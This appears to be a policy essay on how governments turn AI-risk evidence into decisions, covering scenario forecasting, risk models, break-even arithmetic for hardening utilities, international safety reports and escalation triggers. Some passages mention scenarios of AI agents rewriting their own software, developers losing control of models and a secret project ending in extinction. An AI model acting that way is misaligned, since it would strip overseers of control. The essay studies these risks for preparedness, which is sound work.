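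*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead estimates risk with a simple model of attacks by lone individuals, based on historical cases and expert judgement. In that model, a stated increase in what AI can help people do raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Both this report and the epidemic study therefore put the risk at roughly one in a hundred a year once AI is capable enough. Their agreement is modest support for that figure, because both rely on expert judgements about an event that has not happened.

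### Joining scenarios to forecasting questions

An official still needs some idea of which conditions will hold. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenarios with forecasts to get one. They think scenarios alone are too broad to guide a choice of policy, since a set that runs from a country's triumph to its collapse rules out very little. They think forecasts alone are too narrow, because a forecaster can estimate the chance of a naval clash by December, but the official wants to know how threatening a rival will be in 20 years, and nobody can score an answer to that.

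Their solution is to write a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. One RAND scenario for 2050 was a "triumphant" China. The questions for it were whether China would control a certain disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. Each question has to be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. If the forecasts for the whole cluster rose together, an official would have reason to take that scenario more seriously, although no single answer would settle China's future.

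Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock see two advantages in using forecasting questions instead. Precise wording stops analysts who already expect an attack from counting any troop movement as a large one. And a change in the forecast can alert officials before the event being forecast happens.

Metaculus tried something similar for AI in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The two organisations wrote four scenarios for 2030. In one, society agrees to stop AI from advancing much further. In another, an international body controls the only superintelligent system. In the third, companies hand more and more decisions to AI until the human population starts to fall and hardly anyone knows why. In the last, a company's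 secret project ends in extinction. Over two days, about 20 forecasters and specialists identified developments that would push the world towards each scenario, then forecast how government policies would affect them.

One danger they considered was AI agents rewriting their own software to become more capable. They put the chance of this at 90 per cent without rules restricting how such agents could call on AI models, and at 67 per cent with them. They thought there was only a 7 per cent chance that the US government would adopt such rules by 2027. Together these figures imply a forecast of about 88 per cent, but an official learns much more from seeing the three separately. The first two suggest that the rules might help, and the third suggests that they will not be adopted unless somebody pushes for them.

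The figures are too tentative to rely on heavily, though. Five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". The estimates also depend on how the questions were worded. The participants gave an 80 per cent chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030, but a disaster met that definition if it led a single senior official from any of five major powers to express concern publicly.

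It is also unclear whether the 67 per cent is the danger if we learned that the government had adopted the rules, or the danger if we caused it to adopt them. A government that had adopted them might well have taken other precautions, which could account for some of the lower risk. The workshop's other answers give some reason to think so. Participants gave a 5 per cent chance that the government would adopt both these rules and controls on releasing powerful models, and put the danger in that case at 60 per cent. Combined with the 7 and 67 per cent figures, this implies a danger of about 85 per cent with the rules but not the controls, hardly lower than with no rules at all. So few people answered that this could be noise, but an official should ask about it before choosing one policy without the other.

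Another pair of forecasts shows the difference between observing an event and bringing it about. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30 per cent if a moderate catastrophe came first and 10 per cent otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that such a catastrophe had a 20 per cent chance. There would then be a 6 per cent chance of limits after a catastrophe and an 8 per cent chance of limits without an earlier one. Someone who learned only that the United States had imposed limits should therefore have raised the probability that a catastrophe had occurred from 20 to 43 per cent (6/14). But a president who imposed limits would not have made a catastrophe more likely.

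Officials may also learn little from question clusters about the distant risks that divide experts most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which sceptics and people worried about AI spent weeks looking for short-term questions that would bring their views closer. The median pair's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by 22.7 percentage points. They expected the answer to one of the best questions, due by 2030, to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points. The minister is in a better position, because an attack on utilities by 2030 depends on developments that forecasters can check within months.

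### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Forecasting questions help only with futures that somebody has already imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep imagining new ones. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not occurred, and those that have occurred. An analyst who counts only past events misses the first two groups. Under their proposal, one team writes detailed stories of AI disasters, and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each disaster is and what it would cost. Officials use the results, and the teams repeat the process.

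*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the US government should run the same kind of exercise for the most severe AI risks that it already runs for terrorism. In 2024, the government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the south-west. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

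The simplest version of the mathematics comes from ordinary insurance. If N disasters occur over a period and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

When the size of a loss does not depend on how often disasters occur, the expected total loss is the expected number of disasters multiplied by the average loss. If underwriters thought an attack like the one in a scenario would happen once in 100 years on average and cost £10 billion, it would add £100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who adds up several scenarios this way has to make sure they do not overlap. Otherwise the analyst could count a blackout caused by a hostile state during a hospital attack twice.

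Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which is sensible because a vivid story can easily seem likely. They also want the stories to explain what causes what and how people could limit the damage, which would help underwriters judge whether a safeguard would work. They expect the process to calm some fears and raise others, because an underwriter may find that a frightening story needs too many unlikely steps.

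The terrorism exercise supports only the part of the proposal that concerns estimating the loss, L, because insurers in the exercise assume the bomb has gone off and work out what they would lose. It is not a precedent for estimating the probability, p. Underwriters have no record of claims for AI catastrophes, and there is little reason to think their guesses about p would be better than other forecasters'. A credible L would still help the minister, because the break-even probability depends on it. Carpenter and colleagues accept that no amount of story-writing will uncover every danger.

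### Open problems in AI risk models

A quantitative risk model is meant to cover every step from what an AI can do to the harm that results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, sets out one approach. Modellers choose a few representative scenarios and estimate how often attackers would try each one, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. They start with historical data where they can. Experts then estimate how much each figure would change if an AI reached a given score on a relevant test, giving a range as well as a best guess. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

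SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on this method, published the paper by Jackson and colleagues in September 2026. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who identified several unsolved problems.

Most models treat their figures as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has three steps, and AI is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. A strong AI has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, and a weak one has a 30 per cent chance. The average for each step is 60 per cent, so treating the steps as independent gives a 22 per cent chance of completing all three. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, or 38 per cent. Modelling the connections is laborious because the number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from ten in a model with five figures to 45 in a model with ten.

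Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. And they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many of their results are best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can still settle some decisions. If a model that covers only two kinds of attack puts the chance at 5 per cent, and hardening breaks even at 4 per cent, the minister can go ahead, since other kinds of attack would only raise the total. If the same model gave 3 per cent, the minister could not conclude that hardening was a waste of money.

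The hardest problem is checking the models. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can still check parts of a model. A trial like Active Site's can test one assumption about how much AI helps novices. Modellers can also vary each figure to see which ones change the result, and focus on those.

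The workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank safeguards in the same order by how much damage they would prevent, which is often all an official needs to know. But a shared ranking is weaker evidence if the models' figures came from the same experts. Some modellers now use AI systems in place of human experts, who are scarce. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but point out that it is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks the model is meant to measure.

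Some participants wanted AI companies to produce the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them. An organisation that sells services to a company should not later audit it. Independent checks would cost money, but a minister has little reason to trust a company's own estimate of the harm its product might do.

### Finding the probability that would change the decision

When inputs are this uncertain, an analyst can sometimes help more by working backwards from the decision. Suppose a third analyst, less worried than the first two, gives a probability to each of the three rates of AI progress in the UK government's scenarios. She then estimates the chance of a major attack by the end of 2030 if nobody hardens the networks.

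| AI progress | Probability | Chance of attack | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Continues | 50% | 6% | 3.0% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.6% |

Her overall forecast is 7.6 per cent, which is above the 4 per cent at which hardening breaks even, so hardening is worth £200 million. But a minister who doubts her probabilities cannot tell from the 7.6 per cent whether those doubts would change the decision.

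She can answer that by asking how likely slow progress would have to be before hardening stopped being worthwhile. She keeps the other two rates in the same proportion, 5 to 2. If progress does not slow, the chance of an attack is then (5 × 6 + 2 × 20) ÷ 7, or 10 per cent. If s is the probability that progress slows, the overall chance in percentage points is

2s + 10(1 − s) = 10 − 8s.

This equals 4 when s is 0.75. Hardening is therefore worth its cost unless slow progress is more than 75 per cent likely.

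The 75 per cent threshold may be more useful to the minister than the 7.6 per cent forecast, because advisers can use it without agreeing on the exact odds that AI progress will slow. They need only say whether they put those odds above 75 per cent. An adviser who puts slow progress at 60 per cent and one who puts it at 10 per cent would forecast attack risks of 5.2 and 9.2 per cent, but both should support hardening over doing nothing. If new evidence moved the analyst's estimate of slow progress from 30 to 50 per cent, her forecast of attack risk would fall to 6 per cent, but she would still advise hardening.

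The answer is different if the options also include the engineers' smaller package, which costs £60 million and removes 30 per cent of the risk.

| Probability that progress slows | Chance of attack | Net benefit of smaller package | Net benefit of full hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | £240 million | £300 million |
| 30% | 7.6% | £168 million | £180 million |
| 50% | 6% | £120 million | £100 million |
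| 75% | 4% | £60 million | £0 |
| 100% | 2% | £0 | −£100 million |

Full hardening is the better purchase only if the chance of an attack is above 7 per cent, which requires the probability of slow progress to be below 37.5 per cent. The analyst's estimate of 30 per cent is close to that threshold, so a small change in it would change her advice. But at 30 per cent the two packages differ by only £12 million, and the smaller one at least pays for itself at every rate of progress. The minister can therefore be confident about buying one of the packages and should not spend long choosing between them, unless there is reason to think progress will accelerate.

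All these results depend on the analyst's three attack risks, which have much less evidence behind them than the arithmetic might suggest. If each were half as large, her forecast would be 3.8 per cent, and full hardening would stop being worthwhile once slow progress was more than 25 per cent likely. She already believes it is more likely than that. The minister should therefore ask her how she arrived at 2, 6 and 20 per cent before asking anyone for another forecast of AI progress. A trial attack on a replica water network, unlike a survey of AI researchers, could improve those three figures.

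## What governments have done with briefings on AI risk

Governments have received a lot of written advice on AI risk since the start of 2025. Little of it includes a threshold like the 75 per cent one that the minister's analyst worked out. Most of it describes evidence and possible futures, and leaves officials to connect them to a decision. It is fairly easy to find out who the advice was for, but much harder to tell whether anyone acted on it.

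### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February. Governments at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for the series, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on this edition. The published list of nominators includes China and the European Union but not the United States, where many leading AI companies are based.

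The International AI Safety Report aims to help officials with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Officials may lock in ineffective or even harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The dilemma is real, but it is usually easier to escape than this description suggests. David Sencer made the same kind of mistake in 1976 when he told the US government that its choice on swine flu was "go or no go". Officials can often act in stages, as the minister could by buying the smaller package of repairs first. They also rarely need conclusive evidence, only enough to show that the risk exceeds the break-even probability. The dilemma is most severe where both mistakes are hard to undo, as with the open release of a powerful model.

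For the years to 2030, Bengio and colleagues used four scenarios from the OECD, each with a historical comparison.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can handle some longer tasks | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
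| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's Law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The comparisons are helpful because they remind officials that technologies have followed all four paths, but they do not show which path AI will follow. The scenarios also have no probabilities, although the series is meant to let institutions respond to AI risks and "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood".

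A few pages earlier, Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 per cent on the condition that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. An official would have to connect this forecast to the OECD's fourth scenario herself, but the two events are similar enough, though not the same, for her to use 8 to 20 per cent as a first guess at that scenario's probability.

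Some of the contents soon became outdated. The evidence was published before December 2025, when AI agents could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80 per cent success. That length had been doubling roughly every seven months and would have reached three hours in mid-2027 at that rate, but METR measured slightly more than three hours in May 2026. The "stalls" scenario also assumed that progress would hit a limit after 2025, so by the end of 2026 it no longer described a possible future. An official can still ask what would happen if progress stopped now, but AI would be more capable than in that scenario.

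Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. This probably made it easier for so many governments to take part, since China and the European Union would struggle to agree on rules for AI. Bengio and colleagues come close to giving advice, for instance when they call it "essential" to plan for several scenarios. A minister who reads their chapter on managing risks will learn which safeguards exist and how well they work, but will still need someone else to say which are worth the money.

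### The UN panel and an American briefing book

In July 2026 a panel of 40 experts published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is also how the IPCC describes itself. The panel's members come from every region, with some from the United States and China, but they do not represent their governments.

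In its own version of the evidence dilemma, the panel warns that by the time officials have the evidence they need, it may be too late to decide. It does not mention the opposite danger, of acting early on a measure that turns out to be useless, so officials who read only this version would have more reason to hurry. Bengio also led both projects, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two separate groups would be.

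The panel adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. This limits how their officials can use any of the forms of advice described so far. A government without the engineers to run something like the minister's six-month test has to trust a result from another country or a company.

American policymakers got a shorter and more direct briefing book, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. Three researchers wrote it in May 2026 as part of the federation's work with the Future of Life Institute. It is eight pages long and gives no probabilities or dates. It describes the views that AI is mostly hype, that it may lead to superintelligence, and that it is a powerful but "normal" technology which institutions will absorb over decades.

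The paper uses cyberattacks to show why these views matter. People who think AI is hype will consider the danger overrated. Those who think AI is a normal technology will expect better defences to spread and contain the threat. Those who expect superintelligence will fear autonomous attacks that nobody can control, and will want drastic regulation soon. This helps a legislator quickly see why two expert witnesses disagree, but not which one is right.

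The book suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind about a risk, and whether that evidence will arrive before it is too late to act. Russell Alexander asked the swine flu panel much the same thing in 1976. A legislator could ask both questions in any hearing without knowing much about AI.

The book also makes recommendations designed "to hold across different views of AI's future". The first priority is for the government to build up its technical expertise. The book also proposes better testing, early-warning indicators, stricter rules for the riskiest systems, more care over how organisations use AI, help for defenders, and preparation for failures. Preparing for failures suits all three views, because hospitals need backup systems whoever attacks them. Stricter rules for the riskiest systems are harder to justify to someone who thinks AI is hype.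 The book gives no costs and does not rank the proposals after the first, so a legislator with a limited budget would have to estimate the costs and rank the rest before choosing.

The same two organisations had already briefed some American legislators in person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 for about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Participants disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, and some warned against basing policy on any single date. They agreed more easily on "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful whatever happened. The federation later listed options, including a central office for advanced AI risk modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

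Calling these measures "no-regrets" is an overstatement, because a new central office costs money and takes skilled staff from other agencies, and some people would regret it if AI progress slowed. It would be more accurate to call the measures cheap insurance and state what they cost. Officials should also know that the forum was paid for by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, though that does not make the advice wrong.

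### What British departments did with the scenarios

The UK government's scenarios are a better place to look for advice in use, because officials wrote them for other officials. In the foreword to the 2026 set, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wrote that the first set had "been used across government to stress test policies". GO-Science says the scenarios are "in regular demand".

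There is no particular reason to doubt this, but it is a publisher's account of its own product. A department can also use the scenarios to test a policy without then changing it. It would count as having used them if it ran a workshop, found that its plan held up in all five futures and rightly left the plan alone. It would also count if it found a serious weakness and did nothing about it.

The health department adapted the GO-Science scenarios for its own purposes, as described earlier. In September 2026 the energy department published the UK government's *Vision for an AI enabled clean energy system*, which refers to those scenarios but uses a "deliberately stretching" one of its own, in which the energy system largely runs itself. Today a human operator may have to switch off a wind farm when the network is congested. In the scenario, AI agents that control power stations, batteries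 and demand would prevent the congestion.

Officials used the scenario to ask whether current rules would still work. They found that a strange price in one area might result from hundreds of agents reacting to the same signal, and nobody could then trace it to a single decision. Regulators would then have to control the system mainly through its design, including which decisions it automates and how people can check or reverse them. Officials would not have learned this from a forecast of how many energy companies will use AI by 2030.

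But the document is a call for evidence, so for now the scenario has changed the questions the department is asking rather than its policy. The department asked for responses by 6 November 2026 and will use them to write a strategy, which it expects to keep updating because AI changes so fast. We could fairly say the scenario changed policy if, for example, the strategy included a rule that companies must be able to reverse automated decisions, and officials explained that the idea came from the scenario.

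The International AI Safety Report, written for governments around the world, reached Britain's energy department by the same route within seven months. GO-Science cited it in June 2026 when describing what AI could do, and the energy department cited GO-Science in September. This shows that civil servants read each other's work, but it is weaker evidence of influence, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped to run the report's secretariat and to produce the GO-Science document.

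### Officials in workshops and exercises

Some governments have brought officials together to discuss scenarios. On 26 March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped host a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios the participants discussed. In the mildest, AI stops improving. In the next, it falls short of AGI but people rely on it too much. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by two or more rivals, by a single actor, or by nobody.

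The organisers chose these futures to draw attention to neglected risks, so including superintelligence in three of the five does not indicate how likely it is. All three superintelligence scenarios call for international cooperation, although for different purposes, so Canada could begin building relationships without first deciding which of the three to expect. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that Canada could not secure that cooperation alone by urging other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the leading AI powers could join later.

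The Ottawa workshop and the Washington forum both used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule helps officials speak freely, but it also prevents the public from learning whether an intelligence chief or a member of Congress left with a different opinion.

Participants have to do more in RAND's exercises, because they must respond to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one series in which a facilitator plays the US national security adviser and the participants work out what an emergency involving AGI means for the country. The 52 exercises that Girven counted lasted two hours each and took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time in total, or about 13 people per exercise. The participants included researchers and business leaders as well as policymakers. Their choices may show where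 a real government would struggle, but they didn't have to live with the consequences or defend those choices to voters.

### Decisions that came after the advice

Much of what these governments did next was to ask for more evidence. The 2023 summit led to the International AI Safety Report. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025. The energy department is asking for evidence, and GO-Science has updated its scenarios. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) found that existing evidence did not clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. It says the government set up a new AI and Future of Work Unit partly to fill that gap.

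This last case is stronger than most because officials cited a lack of evidence as the reason for their decision. More research is also a reasonable response to this risk, because a unit that measures job losses sooner lets the government respond sooner.

AI companies offer a clearer example of a test result leading to action. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated documents that year describing how they would manage such risks. The United Nations panel reports that leading developers have also begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. Outsiders can see why a company acted when it has written down in advance what it will do at a threshold, but it is much harder to work out which advance in AI, if any, led a government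 to act when the government had named no threshold.

The timing of a policy change can mislead people about its cause. During the 2024 election campaign, Donald Trump promised to repeal his predecessor's main order on AI safety. He revoked it in January 2025, and American policy moved towards faster growth and less regulation. In the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that had cost far less to train than its Western rivals. Someone who knew only what happened that January might conclude that DeepSeek's release caused the policy change.

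Sometimes an event that follows a briefing was already scheduled. The United Nations introduced its panel's findings days before governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 to discuss how to govern AI, but the General Assembly had arranged for both the report and the meeting the year before.

Briefings are also now so frequent that almost any decision will follow one. The British labour assessment, the account of the Capitol forum, the International AI Safety Report, the American briefing book, the new British scenarios and the UN panel's report all came out between January and July 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, then examined their argument for policymakers. It found good evidence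 of rapid progress towards automated research but less understanding of how dangerous this would be, and recommended some preparation anyway. If Congress eventually passes a law on the subject, the timing alone will not show whether any of these documents influenced it.

When a government announces an AI measure soon after a briefing, the announcement is only weak evidence that the briefing was influential. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a briefing is influential. If it is, the government has an 80 per cent chance of announcing a new AI measure within three months. If it is not, the chance is still 60 per cent, because governments announce AI measures often. An announcement should then raise our estimate that the briefing was influential from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)).

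Adoption of an unusual measure would be stronger evidence of a briefing's influence. Suppose the government creates a central office like the one on the Federation of American Scientists' list, and the chance of this was 20 per cent if the briefing was influential and 2 per cent if it was not. The same calculation then gives a 91 per cent chance that the briefing was influential (0.2 ÷ 0.22). These figures are invented, and the 91 per cent assumes that nobody else pressed for the same office. An early draft without the idea, or an official who remembers where it came from, would also help.

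Even then, the advice may have reached people who already agreed with it. Legislators who spend a day at a forum on AGI are probably more worried about AI than those who decline the invitation. If they later propose stricter rules, the forum may have changed their minds, or the organizers may have invited them because they were already likely to do so.

### How to test whether a briefing changes a decision

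A proper test would randomly assign officials to different forms of advice and follow them until they made a real decision. The experiments on national security officials and climate negotiators used random assignment, but measured only what participants believed or said they would support. Following officials until they decide is harder, because researchers need enough real decisions that are similar enough to compare.

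National governments make too few decisions about AI risk to show whether scenarios or conditional estimates lead to more action. Suppose 30 per cent of officials would pay for protection against AI-enabled attacks after reading a set of scenarios, and 50 per cent would do so after reading conditional estimates. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 90 separate decisions in each group, which is more than any country's ministers make on a question such as whether to harden water networks.

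Local councils would be more suitable. England has more than 300, each with its own budget and computer systems. The government could send half of them a briefing built around scenarios and half a briefing built around conditional estimates, using the same evidence in both, and compare their spending a year later. But detecting a true difference of only 10 percentage points would take about 350 councils in each group, which is more than England has. Neighbouring councils also share staff and consultants, so some would read both briefings.

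GO-Science could run a smaller trial now. It already offers to help departments apply its scenarios, and it could choose at random which policy teams to help first. Each team would write down its plan at the start and again six months later. If the teams that received help changed their plans more than the teams still waiting, the help would be the most likely explanation. RAND could run a similar test in its exercises by giving some groups a forecast before the crisis begins and others a set of scenarios. The participants' decisions would still be imaginary, but the researchers would learn at low cost whether the form of the advice makes enough difference to justify a larger trial.

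The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a good result. Spending is the easiest thing to measure, but spending more would be the wrong choice for a council with little to lose from an attack. It would be better to calculate a break-even probability for each council from its costs and defences, and have independent experts estimate whether its risk is above or below that threshold. The better briefing would be the one after which more councils above their threshold bought protection and more of those below it did not.

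## Writing the briefing and the plan that follows from it

A minister who has read five scenarios still has to decide what to fund in the next budget. Before writing the briefing, the analyst has to work out which options are worth funding now, which have a value that depends on how fast AI develops, and which the government can prepare and hold until it needs them.

### Sorting the options

One idea from the stress test against the UK government's scenarios was to add manual controls, so that staff could run pumps and hospital equipment by hand. Suppose these would cost £15 million and cut the damage from an attack by a tenth. Together with the smaller package of repairs, they would cost £75 million. Upgrading to full hardening would cost another £140 million. The table shows the expected net benefit of each at the three rates of AI progress, using the estimates behind the third analyst's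 7.6 per cent forecast.

| AI progress | Chance of attack | Manual controls and smaller package | Adding the upgrade now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 2% | −£1 million | −£104 million |
| Continues | 6% | £147 million | −£32 million |
| Accelerates | 20% | £665 million | £220 million |

The manual controls and smaller package are a robust option. They lose at most £1 million, so the minister can buy them without first resolving the debate about AI progress. The upgrade is worth buying only if progress accelerates.

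But if the minister waits for proof of that before starting on the upgrade, the protection may arrive too late. The government can shorten the delay by preparing the upgrade without installing it yet. Engineers finish the designs, lawyers agree a price with a contractor, and the finance ministry sets the money aside. The drawbacks are that designs go out of date and contractors charge for keeping a price open.

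Sarma and colleagues' distinctions between kinds of AI policy also help in deciding when policies should take effect. The timing of safety measures should depend on demonstrated capabilities, because an AI that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern once it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. Governments therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them.

Support for research should continue throughout, because research programmes take years to mature and it is expensive to stop and restart them whenever forecasts change. This advice applies whatever dates the forecasts give, but whether someone accepts it depends on their values. Sarma and colleagues want the United States to lead in AI, whereas someone who thinks faster AI research is the main danger would not regard paying for more of it as a robust option.

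Labour policy is mostly something to prepare in advance and put into effect once there are observed effects, such as job losses and falling wages. A government that waits for mass unemployment before it designs a response will be years late, because retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance need legislation and money. Sarma and colleagues also accept that retraining may not be enough if AI replaces many kinds of work at once.

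### Preparing too early or too late

People who want governments to prepare now argue that preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have hired engineers and built testing laboratories sooner than necessary, but both will have been useful in the meantime.

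The opposing argument is that early action has drawbacks that are harder to see. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present ones. Rules written too soon may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, obstruct open-source developers, or stop defenders from using AI tools. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the claim that acting late is worse than acting early can, taken far enough, justify almost any precaution.

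One approach is to look for measures that are useful in many futures. That works for testing laboratories, but some measures, such as restrictions on open models, are harmful if they come too early or too late. For these, it helps to compare the two harms directly.

Suppose each year of being ready too early costs a, and each year of being late costs b. Let P be the chance that the danger has arrived by the date on which the government plans to be ready. Moving that date back by a year costs about b if the danger has already arrived and saves about a if it has not. The best date is where these balance:

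P × b = (1 − P) × a, so P = a ÷ (a + b).

If being late is three times as bad as being early, P is 25 per cent. An official preparing for AGI who accepted the expert panel's dates would then aim for 2039 rather than the median of 2050 (both dates assume that AGI arrives this century). If being late and being early were equally bad, the official would aim for the median.

This supports Sarma and colleagues' advice to assume the shorter plausible timelines for security, where building a testing laboratory too early has little downside, but it doesn't support adopting every rule as quickly.

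### Setting a trigger

A *trigger* is an observable event, named in advance, that prompts a review or change of plan. It needs an indicator, a threshold, an owner who watches the indicator, and a response. For the upgrade, the indicator could be how often AI agents break into a copy of the networks without expert help. The head of the government's cyber agency could be the owner, and the response could be a recommendation to the minister within a month.

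The right level for triggering a response depends on how long the response takes. Suppose engineers expect serious trouble once agents succeed in half their attempts. Suppose also that success rates are rising by 10 percentage points every three months and the upgrade takes a year to install. The success rate would rise by 40 points in that year, so the engineers would have to start installing the upgrade when the rate reached 10 per cent. If installation took only three months, they could wait until it reached 40 per cent.

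The agency also has to choose how many successes to count as reaching that level. Suppose the agents make 40 attempts. If their true success rate is 10 per cent, they have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least twice. If their true rate is 2 per cent, the chance is still 19 per cent, and the result would be a false alarm. Requiring four successes would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 1 per cent, but the agency would then miss a true rate of 10 per cent about 42 per cent of the time. Two successes is the better choice if a false alarm only means that somebody writes an unnecessary recommendation, as it does here. It would be a poor choice if two successes automatically released £140 million.

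Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to organise regular reassessment, and they warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think trigger levels are hard to choose in advance, experts will dispute what it means to reach them, and the best response will depend on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

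This is good advice for expensive responses, but policy may also have stayed the same because nobody had agreed beforehand what to do when AI reached a milestone. Giving a named official a deadline to bring the minister a recommendation makes the result harder to ignore and leaves the minister free to decide.

The owner also has to be able to observe the indicator. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans based on long timelines if AI can complete multiweek software projects alone, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test whether AI can complete such projects, but most of the data on research automation are inside AI companies, which may be reluctant to share them.

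Automatic responses make sense when delay is dangerous and a false alarm would do little harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for sorting AI incidents. Officials would escalate an incident before anyone had confirmed harm if an AI had helped someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) had leaked, or if a developer had lost control of its model. They would also escalate severe incidents that spread across borders. A near miss that revealed a wider weakness would lead only to an alert, in which officials share information or offer help. Escalation brings governments together without committing them to a particular remedy, so a false alarm would usually do little harm.

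### Finding out what a government must be able to do

A trigger is useless if the government can't carry out the planned response. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a way to find gaps in a government's ability to respond without first forecasting which crisis will happen. Defence and emergency planners already use similar methods.

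Planning for the most likely crisis can fail even when the forecast is roughly right. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those rated less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

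Mengesha and colleagues began with a library of just under 30 scenarios in four groups: AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled biological threats, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each group they chose three either-or questions and looked for scenarios to cover the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. This method makes the choice of scenarios easier to inspect. American emergency planners had earlier used a set in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities they derived from it.

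They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off access to an AI system already in use. For each scenario, raters ask whether the situation calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

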